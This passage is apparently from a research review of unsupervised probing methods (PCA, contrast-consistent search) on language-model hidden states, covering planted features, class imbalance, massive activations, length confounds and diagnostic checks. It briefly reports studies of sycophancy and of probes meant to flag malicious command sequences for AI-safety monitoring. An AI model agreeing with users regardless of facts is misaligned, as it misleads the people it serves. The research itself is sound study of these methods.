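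In Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS runs followed Alice's opinion, but PC1 remained accurate. Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, and PC1 chose the correct topic for all the passages, including those about companies. When the model completed the sentence itself, its accuracy on companies fell from 96% without Alice's dislike of capitalism in the prompt to 39% with it, presumably because it was predicting what she would say. So PC1 doesn't always follow the answer a model is about to give. However, PC1 came from hidden states after the prompt had stated an answer, whereas the model's own answer came from the point before.

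Farquhar and colleagues also changed the instructions without planting a feature, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. PC1 was more accurate in Chinchilla when the prompt included an instruction to take each question literally and avoid myths. They treat this as a problem because a direction for knowledge should not depend on such details. Laurito and colleagues found the results on TruthfulQA too variable to interpret, but saw the same effect with Mistral-7B on CommonClaim, another set of true and false claims, where the instruction raised PC1's accuracy from 66% to 79%. Also attributing the answers to a "Professor Smith" made no further difference.

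This counts against PC1 if PC1 is supposed to track all the knowledge stored in the model, because a warning about myths should not change its scores. If PC1 is instead meant to track the model's own verdict on a claim, the scores should change whenever the warning changes that verdict, which it could do.

### A professor's answer, punctuation and verb tense

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a wider range of methods and more realistic features in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Their experiments with planted features used a version of Llama 3.1 8B not trained as a chatbot, and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Each prompt gave a problem and two solutions, one correct and one incorrect, followed by the claim that the first was more correct. One member of each contrast pair ended in "True" and the other in "False".

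They added one feature at a time, always unrelated to which solution was correct.

| Planted feature | How they added it | Loss of accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's agreement | A sentence gives a professor's answer, which matches one of the solutions | More than 10 points |
| Punctuation | One solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Up to 5 points |
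| Verb tense | One solution is in the past or future tense | Up to 2 points |

The methods included PC1, CCS, random directions and asking the model. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the losses differ because the professor's agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

Salience may be only part of the explanation. A professor's answer is evidence about a mathematics problem, and the model had no information that the professor was right only half the time. The answer could therefore change the model's assessment of the solutions, which would make even a perfect direction for that assessment less accurate. The word "banana" is irrelevant to a film, so it shouldn't have this effect. Finding a direction on the original prompts and applying it to the changed ones could separate the two explanations. If accuracy fell as much as it did when PCA was run on the changed prompts,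 the model's assessment would have changed, and not just the direction that PCA finds.

These results also somewhat overstate how well the unsupervised methods would work without labels. Canavan and colleagues chose the sign with the higher AUROC and the layer where CCS did best on the original problems, and both choices require labels.

### Political leaning and toxicity

Two further datasets contain naturally occurring competing features. One is LIAR, a set of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement is labelled for factual correctness and political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. The prompt contained either a claim that the statement was left-wing or a claim that it was factually correct.

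When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method agreed more with the labels for leaning than with those for factual correctness. When it asked about correctness, PC1 and all the other methods except combinations of many principal components still agreed more with the labels for leaning.

Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, labelled for features such as toxicity and sexual explicitness. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, PC1 matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the explicitness labels. The only exception was bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels examples and then sees its own labels in later prompts.

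These results seem to conflict with those of Maiya and colleagues, whose PC1 directions followed the criterion in the prompt. Some of the difference may arise because Maiya and colleagues used models trained to follow instructions, while Canavan and colleagues used one without that training, which may respond less to instructions in a prompt. For LIAR, another reason could be that a statement's political leaning is often clear from the text, but checking the statement requires outside knowledge that a small model may lack, so the model may represent correctness only faintly. That explanation fits Civil Comments less well, because both features are visible in the comment.

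On LIAR, PC1 may have found the model's verdict on correctness rather than missed it. If the model tends to judge statements from one side of politics to be correct, a direction for its verdict will match political leaning. Results from a supervised probe support this reading. The probe was trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, which have no political content, so it should have learned something close to a direction for truth. Yet its scores on LIAR also agreed more with political leaning. Comparing PC1 with the model's own answers, as well as with the two sets of labels, would help show whether PC1 tracks the model's verdict.

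### What centring does to unbalanced answers

In *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023), Angsten and Hays examined how centring causes unbalanced data to lose truth signal. In the extreme case, where "Yes" is correct for every question, centring gives the true and false versions the same average position along the truth direction, so they expected accuracy to fall to 50%.

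Unbalanced answers can cause errors even if the direction is exactly right. With p as the share of questions whose answer is "Yes", the truth part of a centred difference is

2a(t − (2p − 1)),

where a is the strength of truth and t is +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No". If 90% of the answers are "Yes", this equals 0.4a for those questions and −3.6a for the others. The "Yes" questions are now close to the threshold of zero. With a = 2 and noise of variance 1 in each hidden state, only 71% of them end up on the correct side. Overall accuracy is 74%, compared with 99.8% for balanced answers. AUROC doesn't change, because all the scores have moved by the same amount, and a better threshold would restore the accuracy.

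Angsten and Hays tested CCS on some of the models and datasets from the original study. They unbalanced the datasets by leaving out some of the questions with one of the two answers. On film reviews, both accuracy and AUROC fell considerably once the split reached 20/80. The fall in AUROC means the direction itself had become worse, not just the threshold. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the decline was smaller and became considerable only at about 10/90.

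Truth has 64% of its balanced variance at a 20/80 class split and 36% at 10/90, according to the class-balance formula 4p(1 − p). If CCS behaved like PCA, these percentages would roughly estimate how strong the next feature was relative to truth in each dataset. CCS also rewards consistency, so the comparison is only approximate.

### The surprise with incorrect solutions

Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training data from none to all. They used one solution per prompt and always tested how well the direction ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. When all the training solutions were correct, PC1 and CCS did much worse than with balanced data, as expected. When all were incorrect, both did as well as with balanced data or better.

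The formula gives a variance of zero for both of these cases, because every solution in the training set has the same label. Canavan and colleagues describe the result as surprising and do not explain it.

One possible explanation is that the formula should use the model's verdicts instead of the labels. A small model will accept some incorrect solutions, so its verdicts can vary even when the labels do not. Suppose it accepts 90% of the correct solutions and 40% of the incorrect ones. If q is the share of all solutions it accepts, the variance of its verdicts is 4q(1 − q) times the variance under an even split.

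| Training solutions | Share accepted (q) | Relative variance of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All incorrect | 40% | 0.96 |
| Half correct, half incorrect | 65% | 0.91 |
| All correct | 90% | 0.36 |

The acceptance rates are invented, but the pattern they produce matches the experiment. Any model that accepts nearly all correct solutions and about half of the incorrect ones would produce this pattern. PC1 computed from incorrect solutions alone could then track the verdict, and it would also track the verdict on correct solutions.

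The same idea could explain why unbalanced answers lowered accuracy less on RTE than on film reviews. RTE is harder for some models. For example, Schouten and Bloem report CCS accuracies of 54% on RTE and 87% on film reviews in Llama-2-7b. A model that makes more mistakes gives more evenly divided verdicts on an unbalanced dataset. But its accuracy also has less room to fall, so this evidence is weak.

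Results were worse on Ctrl-Z, a dataset of sequences of ten computer commands. Some sequences are safe, and others download and run a harmless stand-in for malware. With training sets that were 99% or 100% safe, the AUROC of PC1 and the other unsupervised methods never exceeded 0.75. At 99% safe, the formula gives the judged feature only 4% of the variance it has in balanced data. But imbalance can't be the only problem, because performance was already poor with balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the team's blog post about the study, attributes this partly to other salient features, such as length.

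In Ctrl-Z, a weaker model wrote at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. A method could use this difference to separate the two groups without recognising malware.

### Questions with no right answer

A useful score should also indicate when a question has no right answer. Canavan and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 70B by combining GSM8K solutions with normative political claims, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. They wanted correct solutions to score high, incorrect ones low, and political claims in between.

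They measured relative confidence as

½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²],

where G stands for the scores on mathematics, P for the scores on politics, and μ for the mean of each. If all the political claims have the same score, halfway between the correct and incorrect solutions, the value is 1. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, it is 0.5.

Every unsupervised method, including PC1, stayed below 0.6, as did the methods trained on an easier task. If the means were equal, a value of 0.6 would mean that the political scores were still 82% as spread out as the mathematical ones. Some of these methods ranked the GSM8K solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, so good performance on questions with answers did not guarantee cautious scores on questions without them.

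Low values can have different causes. CCS partly separated mathematics from politics, which increases the gap between the means. Mixing the two datasets had in effect planted a new feature, the source of the text. Bootstrapped prompting treated the political claims as factual and ended up marking all the liberal ones as correct. For PC1, a wide spread of political scores would also fit Lu and colleagues' finding that the directions for support for a value statement and belief in a fact overlap heavily. A claim the model supports would then score much like one it considers true.

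### Centring each cluster separately

Laurito and colleagues proposed cluster normalisation to remove unwanted features before PCA. It changes the centring step as follows.

1. Average the two hidden states in each contrast pair.
2. Group these averages with a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Within each cluster, centre and rescale the "positive" states and the "negative" states separately.
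4. Run PCA on the differences as before.

The truth of the stated answer has opposite signs in the two versions, so averaging them cancels it and keeps whatever the versions share. In the earlier example, the averages would form one cluster for "Banana" and another for "Shed". Centring the differences separately for each cluster subtracts (10, 3) from the first group and (10, −3) from the second, leaving only truth.

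The table gives accuracies for Mistral-7B in per cent, always measured against the right answers.

| Experiment | PC1, ordinary centring | PC1, cluster normalisation | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| CommonClaim, plain prompt | 66 | 66 | 81 |
| CommonClaim, with the instruction to avoid myths | 79 | 79 | 81 |

The method worked well when the planted feature was random words. When it was Alice's opinion, the method barely helped PC1, although it raised the accuracy of CCS from 56% to 77%. It made no difference on CommonClaim, which had no planted feature to remove. When Canavan and colleagues tried it on GSM8K with the professor's answer as the planted feature, neither PC1 nor CCS improved much.

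The form of the planted feature may explain this. "Banana" and "Shed" are the same two words in every prompt, so they produce clear clusters. The professor's answer is a different number in each problem, so the averages may not cluster by which solution that number matches.

Cluster normalisation could also remove the judged property. The two versions of a pair contain the same film review, so their average reflects whether the review is favourable. If the algorithm grouped the favourable reviews together, every review in that cluster would have the same correct answer, and centring would remove the truth signal as it does in an unbalanced dataset. Laurito and colleagues note that their method assumes the averages contain no information about the correct answer. The 81% result with random words suggests that this was not a serious problem in that experiment, but it could be in others.

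### Combining components and adding easy labels

When PC1 tracks the wrong feature, a later component may track the right one. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined the scores from the first 128 or 256 components and tried two ways of weighting them.

Consensus weighting uses no labels. It adds the components one at a time, with a weight of +1 if a component agrees with the current combination on more than half of the examples and −1 otherwise. The other way uses labels from an easy task, the statements about which of two numbers is larger. Each component gets a weight proportional to

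exp((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1),

where the AUROC measures how well it separates true from false on the easy task. A component with an AUROC of 0.9 therefore gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance.

Only methods that combined components avoided tracking political leaning on LIAR when the prompt asked about facts. They did not solve the problem on Civil Comments. On the mixture of mathematics and politics, the combination weighted by easy labels ranked the GSM8K solutions poorly.

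The scores in a combination are not rescaled, so components with large variance have more influence than their weights alone would suggest. When Canavan and colleagues gave every score the same variance on the GSM8K problems with the professor's answer, accuracy fell. Equal variance gives hundreds of minor components, many of them probably noise, as much influence as the leading ones. The combinations therefore still depend partly on the assumption that important features have high variance.

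Easy labels can also replace PCA. The supervised probe trained on number comparisons doesn't use the target dataset, so imbalance in that dataset can't affect it. With Llama 3.1 70B, it reached an AUROC of 0.87 on Ctrl-Z, well above any unsupervised method trained on mostly safe commands. With the 8B model, it reached only 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS reached when trained on balanced data. Canavan and colleagues also trained a probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together. Like the probe trained on easy labels alone, it tracked political leaning on LIAR and toxicity on Civil Comments.

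For unbalanced data, they suggest using a weak classifier to assign rough labels and then resampling the training set to balance them, but they did not test this. It would probably help little when one class is very rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 command sequences are malicious and the classifier correctly labels 80% of each class. It will flag 8 malicious sequences and 198 safe ones. A training set drawn half from the flagged sequences and half from the rest would still be only about 2% malicious. The judged feature's variance would rise from 4% to about 8% of its value in balanced data.

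## Observations of surface features in ordinary data

In a planted-feature experiment, the researcher knows which unwanted feature to look for. Ordinary texts naturally differ in length, punctuation and vocabulary, and these differences often correlate with quality. PC1 can therefore agree with human ratings even if it tracks only these surface features.

### A few very large coordinates

Some unwanted variance comes from the model rather than the texts. In many models, a few coordinates of the hidden state hold values far larger than the rest. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the largest value in LLaMA2-7B was about 2,600, while the median magnitude was 0.2. The large values appeared in the same two of the 4,096 coordinates regardless of the text, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Replacing them with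 their averages had almost no effect on performance, but setting them to zero ruined it. The model apparently uses these values as constants, so they contain very little information about the text.

Subtracting the mean in PCA would remove these values if they were constant, but they vary slightly across texts. Across 100 texts, the largest had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. The ordinary coordinates that Sun and colleagues checked had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6. If the other 4,095 coordinates were independent and had standard deviations of 0.5, their variances would add up to about 1,000, compared with 141² ≈ 20,000 for the large one. PC1 would therefore point almost exactly along the large coordinate.

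Whether these large values affect a study depends on which token the researcher uses. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, they occur only at the first token, so a researcher who uses the last token avoids them. In LLaMA2-7B, they also occur at the first full stop, which is the last token of many one-sentence texts. If 1% of the texts in a collection had one sentence and the rest had several, the large coordinate would have a variance of about 0.01 × 0.99 × 2,557², or 65,000, and PC1 would separate the one-sentence texts from the others.

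This may help explain why Schouten and Bloem found that PC1 fell to chance at the full stop in Llama-2-7b on short statements about cities. If the prompt contained no earlier full stop or line break, the final full stop would have carried the large values. Subtracting one version of a pair from the other would cancel most of them, but a small remainder could outweigh the truth signal. The explanation fits the Amazon reviews less well, because most reviews contain several full stops.

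Averaging the hidden states of all the tokens in a text would instead make PC1 mostly track the text's length. A value of 2,557 at the first token adds about 51 to the average for a 50-token text but only about 26 for a 100-token text, while the averages of ordinary coordinates vary by less than one. Leaving the first token out of the average removes most of this effect.

Newer models behave similarly. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, the hidden state of the affected token keeps nearly the same direction across inputs and later layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) identifies massive activations as the main reason a text's hidden states concentrate in a few directions in the middle layers.

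The last layer has another kind of large coordinate. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and found between 4 and 38 last-layer coordinates with extreme values on at least half of all inputs. In five of the models, these coordinates clearly favoured common words. When the researchers set all but the 36 such coordinates in Pythia-12B to zero, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 passages. At the last layer, PC1 could therefore partly track whether the model predicts a common word next. But Macocco and colleagues selected coordinates by their typical size, and a large coordinate affects PCA only if it also varies.

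*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) looked at variance directly in four older models, including BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet. The value of the coordinate with the greatest variance often depended on whether the token was a full stop or came first in the text. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated comparisons between hidden states barely changed the models' predictions.

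Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found that a word's position on the top two principal components of word embeddings reflected how common the word is. A researcher could easily mistake a frequency direction for a quality direction if better writers use rarer words.

### Standardising coordinates and dropping components

Standardising means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 141 then has the same variance as any other, so it can't determine PC1 by itself. PC1 instead becomes the feature that the most coordinates share. If k standardised coordinates all correlate with each other at ρ and with nothing else, the variance along their common direction is

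1 + (k − 1)ρ.

Suppose length affects 1,000 coordinates, pleasantness affects another 500, and ρ is 0.1 in both groups. The variance is then about 101 along the length direction and 51 along the pleasantness direction, so PC1 still tracks length. Standardising removes the effect of a few large coordinates, but not the effect of a surface feature spread over many coordinates.

Freire and colleagues standardised their vectors before PCA, so a single large coordinate can't explain why PC1 of text-embedding-ada-002 ranked pleasantness well, but positive wording still could.

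Dropping the top component makes the old PC2 the new PC1. In Schouten and Bloem's result on cities, PC2 still tracked truth at the full stop, so dropping PC1 there would have made the truth-tracking component the top one. On film reviews, it would have discarded the component that tracked truth. It isn't possible to tell from the variances alone which case applies.

Timkey and van Schijndel compared both methods by checking how well similarities between word vectors matched human judgements. Standardising was more reliable and improved the match in nearly every layer. Dropping the top seven components usually helped too, but not in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. They tested pairs of words, so their results are only indirect evidence about PC1 of whole texts.

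Mu and Viswanath computed the top components over the entire vocabulary, not over the dataset they were testing, and then removed them. A researcher could similarly compute the top components of the activations for a general collection of texts, then remove them from the activations for the rated texts before running PCA. This resembles contrastive PCA and, like it, would remove the judged property if that property was prominent in the general collection.

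### Longer legal answers

Length can be prominent in hidden states for reasons other than large coordinates. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many separate features. Responses under 1,000 tokens activated a different group of features from responses over 8,000 tokens, and the separation was clearer in middle and late layers. Harder problems may get longer responses, so the groups could partly reflect difficulty.

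*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how completely length can coincide with quality in a dataset. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). The prompt set the level for six qualities, including analytical depth, completeness and precision. Practising lawyers then made 1,530 choices, each between two answers of different levels.

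The longer answer had the higher intended quality in 99.3% of these comparisons. A direction that tracked only length would therefore appear to track quality almost perfectly.

A length score would agree with the lawyers about as often as they agreed with each other. The lawyers chose the higher-level answer 66.9% of the time, so a length score, which favours that answer, would match about 67% of their choices. An individual lawyer matched the majority of the others on the same task and pair of levels 66.2% of the time, although the lawyers usually saw different versions of the answers. A researcher who compared PC1 only with these choices might conclude that it judged as well as a lawyer, even if it tracked only length.

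Yang and colleagues then reversed the length difference. For 300 of the original comparisons, they kept the excellent answer and had Claude write a new version of the weaker one. The new version was meant to be longer than the excellent answer by as much as the original had been shorter, so its target length was 2w_E − w_B words, where w_E and w_B are the word counts of the excellent answer and the original weaker one. Twelve of the original lawyers judged the new pairs.

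The lawyers chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%. A direction that tracked only length would have dropped from about 99% accuracy on the intended levels to zero, because every new version was longer than the excellent answer. It would still have matched 56.3% of the lawyers' choices. The test therefore exposes such a direction much more clearly when it is scored against intended quality rather than human preference.

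To estimate how much of the original preference was due to length, Yang and colleagues assumed that the reversal changed only the sign of the length effect:

before = 50 + Q + L and after = 50 + Q − L.

Here L is the part of the preference associated with length, Q is the rest, and all values are percentages. This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about a third of the original 20.3-point advantage is not associated with length (34%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 57%). That estimate depends on the assumption of symmetry, because the lawyers chose the longer, weaker answers more often after the reversal.

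The other two thirds are not necessarily bias. A longer legal answer may cover more exceptions and explain its reasoning better, and completeness was one of the qualities the prompts varied. The rewritten answers may also have gained useful analysis with the extra words. Among the original pairs, a larger difference in length did not clearly make the lawyers more likely to choose the better answer. They chose it 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences and 65.7% of the time in the quarter with the largest.

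Treating all length as bias can make reward models worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two methods that made reward scores depend less on length. Both lowered overall agreement with human preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. In other cases, length clearly adds nothing. Early essay-scoring programs gave higher marks when someone repeated sentences or whole paragraphs, and *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) cites evidence that the problem persists in newer systems.

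### Surface cues inside grader models

A direction that follows a model's own verdict will also follow the surface features that influence that verdict. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied these influences in seven models that scored answers from 1 to 10. They took 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and made a favourable and an unfavourable version of each answer for each of seven types of cue. For example, they labelled an answer as coming from GPT-4 or GPT-2, or added that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful. The cues were meant to leave the factual content unchanged.

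Unfavourable cues lowered the average score in every model, by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable cues had much smaller effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, negative reviews had the largest effect, at 1.56 points, while a negative tone made almost no difference.

Xu and colleagues then compared the hidden states for the original and altered answers in three open models. In Llama-3.1-8B, three to five directions accounted for the change caused by each type of cue. Adding a cue's main direction to the hidden states of original answers reproduced the biased scores, and subtracting it from those of altered answers brought the scores back towards normal. Random directions of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. On three benchmarks that the researchers had not used to find the directions, projections onto them also predicted which altered answers would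 lose at least one point, with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that saw only the text.

This is good evidence that surface cues can move a grader's scores along a few directions. It is weaker evidence about PCA without labels, because Xu and colleagues added the cues themselves and found the directions by comparing known pairs of original and altered answers. They used only pairs whose scores had changed substantially. When they ran PCA on the individual hidden states, the original and altered answers overlapped along the components that held more than 80% of the variance. Elsewhere the paper mentions a PCA plot in which the two groups separate, so this is not settled. If the overlap is typical, PC1 of ordinary data would miss these cues.

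### Marks for undergraduate assignments

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, examined surface features that nobody had added or altered. They collected 761 marked psychology assignments from three British universities and had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark them. They measured 33 features, such as length, variety of vocabulary and sentence complexity, in each of the 608 assignments set aside for testing.

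A weighted average of the three models' marks correlated significantly with 20 of the features, while the human marks correlated significantly with only five. The difference depended on the university.

| University | Features that correlated more strongly with machine marks than with human marks |
|---|---|
| Manchester Metropolitan | 29 of 33 |
| Cambridge | 27 of 33 |
| Nottingham | 14 of 33 |

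Corsi and colleagues also reduced the 33 features to six components. These components and the university together explained 38.5% of the variance in the averaged machine marks and 11.1% of the variance in the human marks. Averaging makes marks easier to predict by removing some random variation, but the same predictors still explained 32% to 37% of the variance in the individual models' marks. Random variation in human marking probably explains another part of the gap.

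Length predicted both the human and the machine marks, so a direction that tracked length would also have agreed somewhat with the human markers. Sentence complexity predicted only the machine marks, so a direction that matched the models' verdicts could depend on sentence complexity even though the human markers gave it no detectable weight.

Neither *Inside the Unfair Judge* nor the marking study tests an unlabelled PC1 as a judgement direction. The marking study did use PCA, but on measured features of the texts rather than on hidden states.

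*Sampling Reveals Style* comes closer. It runs PCA without labels on the hidden states of ordinary responses, though it looks for dimensions of style instead of quality. Results varied greatly between models. In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35.3% of the axes matched a stylistic change that people had asked for, about half the share in Qwen3.5-4B. DeepSeek's leading components mostly reflected formatting. The study did not control for length or features such as bullet points, so some of the matching axes may partly track those too.

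*PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts, and converted the top ten components into the words they favoured. One end favoured words such as "reasoning" and "fact", while the other favoured a mixture of words of agreement, such as "indeed", and rare code fragments with no clear connection to sycophancy. Components can therefore mix the intended property with unrelated features even when the data are designed to target it.

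### Checks for surface features

It helps to look at the entries of PC1's vector before interpreting it. If one or two of them account for most of its squared length, PC1 probably reflects a large coordinate, and the researcher should standardise the data and repeat the analysis. Six further checks each detect a different error.

1. Correlate the scores with length, punctuation and the frequency of the words used. This detects a direction that simply follows form. Suppose the scores correlate at 0.6 with ratings and 0.8 with length, and the ratings correlate at 0.6 with length. The correlation between scores and ratings after controlling for length is (0.6 − 0.8 × 0.6)/√((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.25. Because length can carry real quality, this may understate how well the direction tracks quality, so both figures are worth reporting.

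2. Compare PC1 with a score based only on length and with a classifier that sees only how often each word occurs. This guards against crediting PC1 with a result that the dataset makes easy. On the original *JudgmentBench* pairs, no direction could do noticeably better than length at identifying the intended level. On the pleasantness scenarios, the model of averaged word vectors came close to PC1 of text-embedding-ada-002.

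3. Test the direction on pairs matched on form. If its accuracy falls to chance when the two texts have the same length, it had relied on length. *reWordBench* (2025) applied this check to responses selected by two reward models, keeping only pairs that differed by at most three tokens. The new model's responses still won 52% to 58% of comparisons. But only 100 to 250 pairs remained in each test, which gives a standard error of 3 to 5 points, so the lower figures could be due to chance.

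4. Reword the texts while keeping their quality the same. The scores should stay roughly constant, and a large change reveals sensitivity to form that matched pairs may miss. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) tests reward models with rewrites that have the same content but different lengths. People need to confirm that quality hasn't changed, as Xu and colleagues had them do for their changes to wordiness and tone.

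5. Refit PC1 on another dataset and apply each direction to the other's texts. This detects features that match quality in only one collection. The second dataset should have a different relationship between form and quality, because two datasets in which longer texts are better will both reward a length direction. The adversarial pairs of LLMBar, in which the shorter answer is usually right, would expose a direction that favoured longer texts.

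6. Compare PC1 with many random directions at the same layer and token, choosing their signs in the same way. This shows whether almost any direction would have worked, as random probes did on some easy datasets. It can also reveal a large coordinate. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 141 and the other 4,095 are independent with standard deviations of 0.5, the scores on most random directions will correlate with PC1 scores at more than 0.9, ignoring sign.
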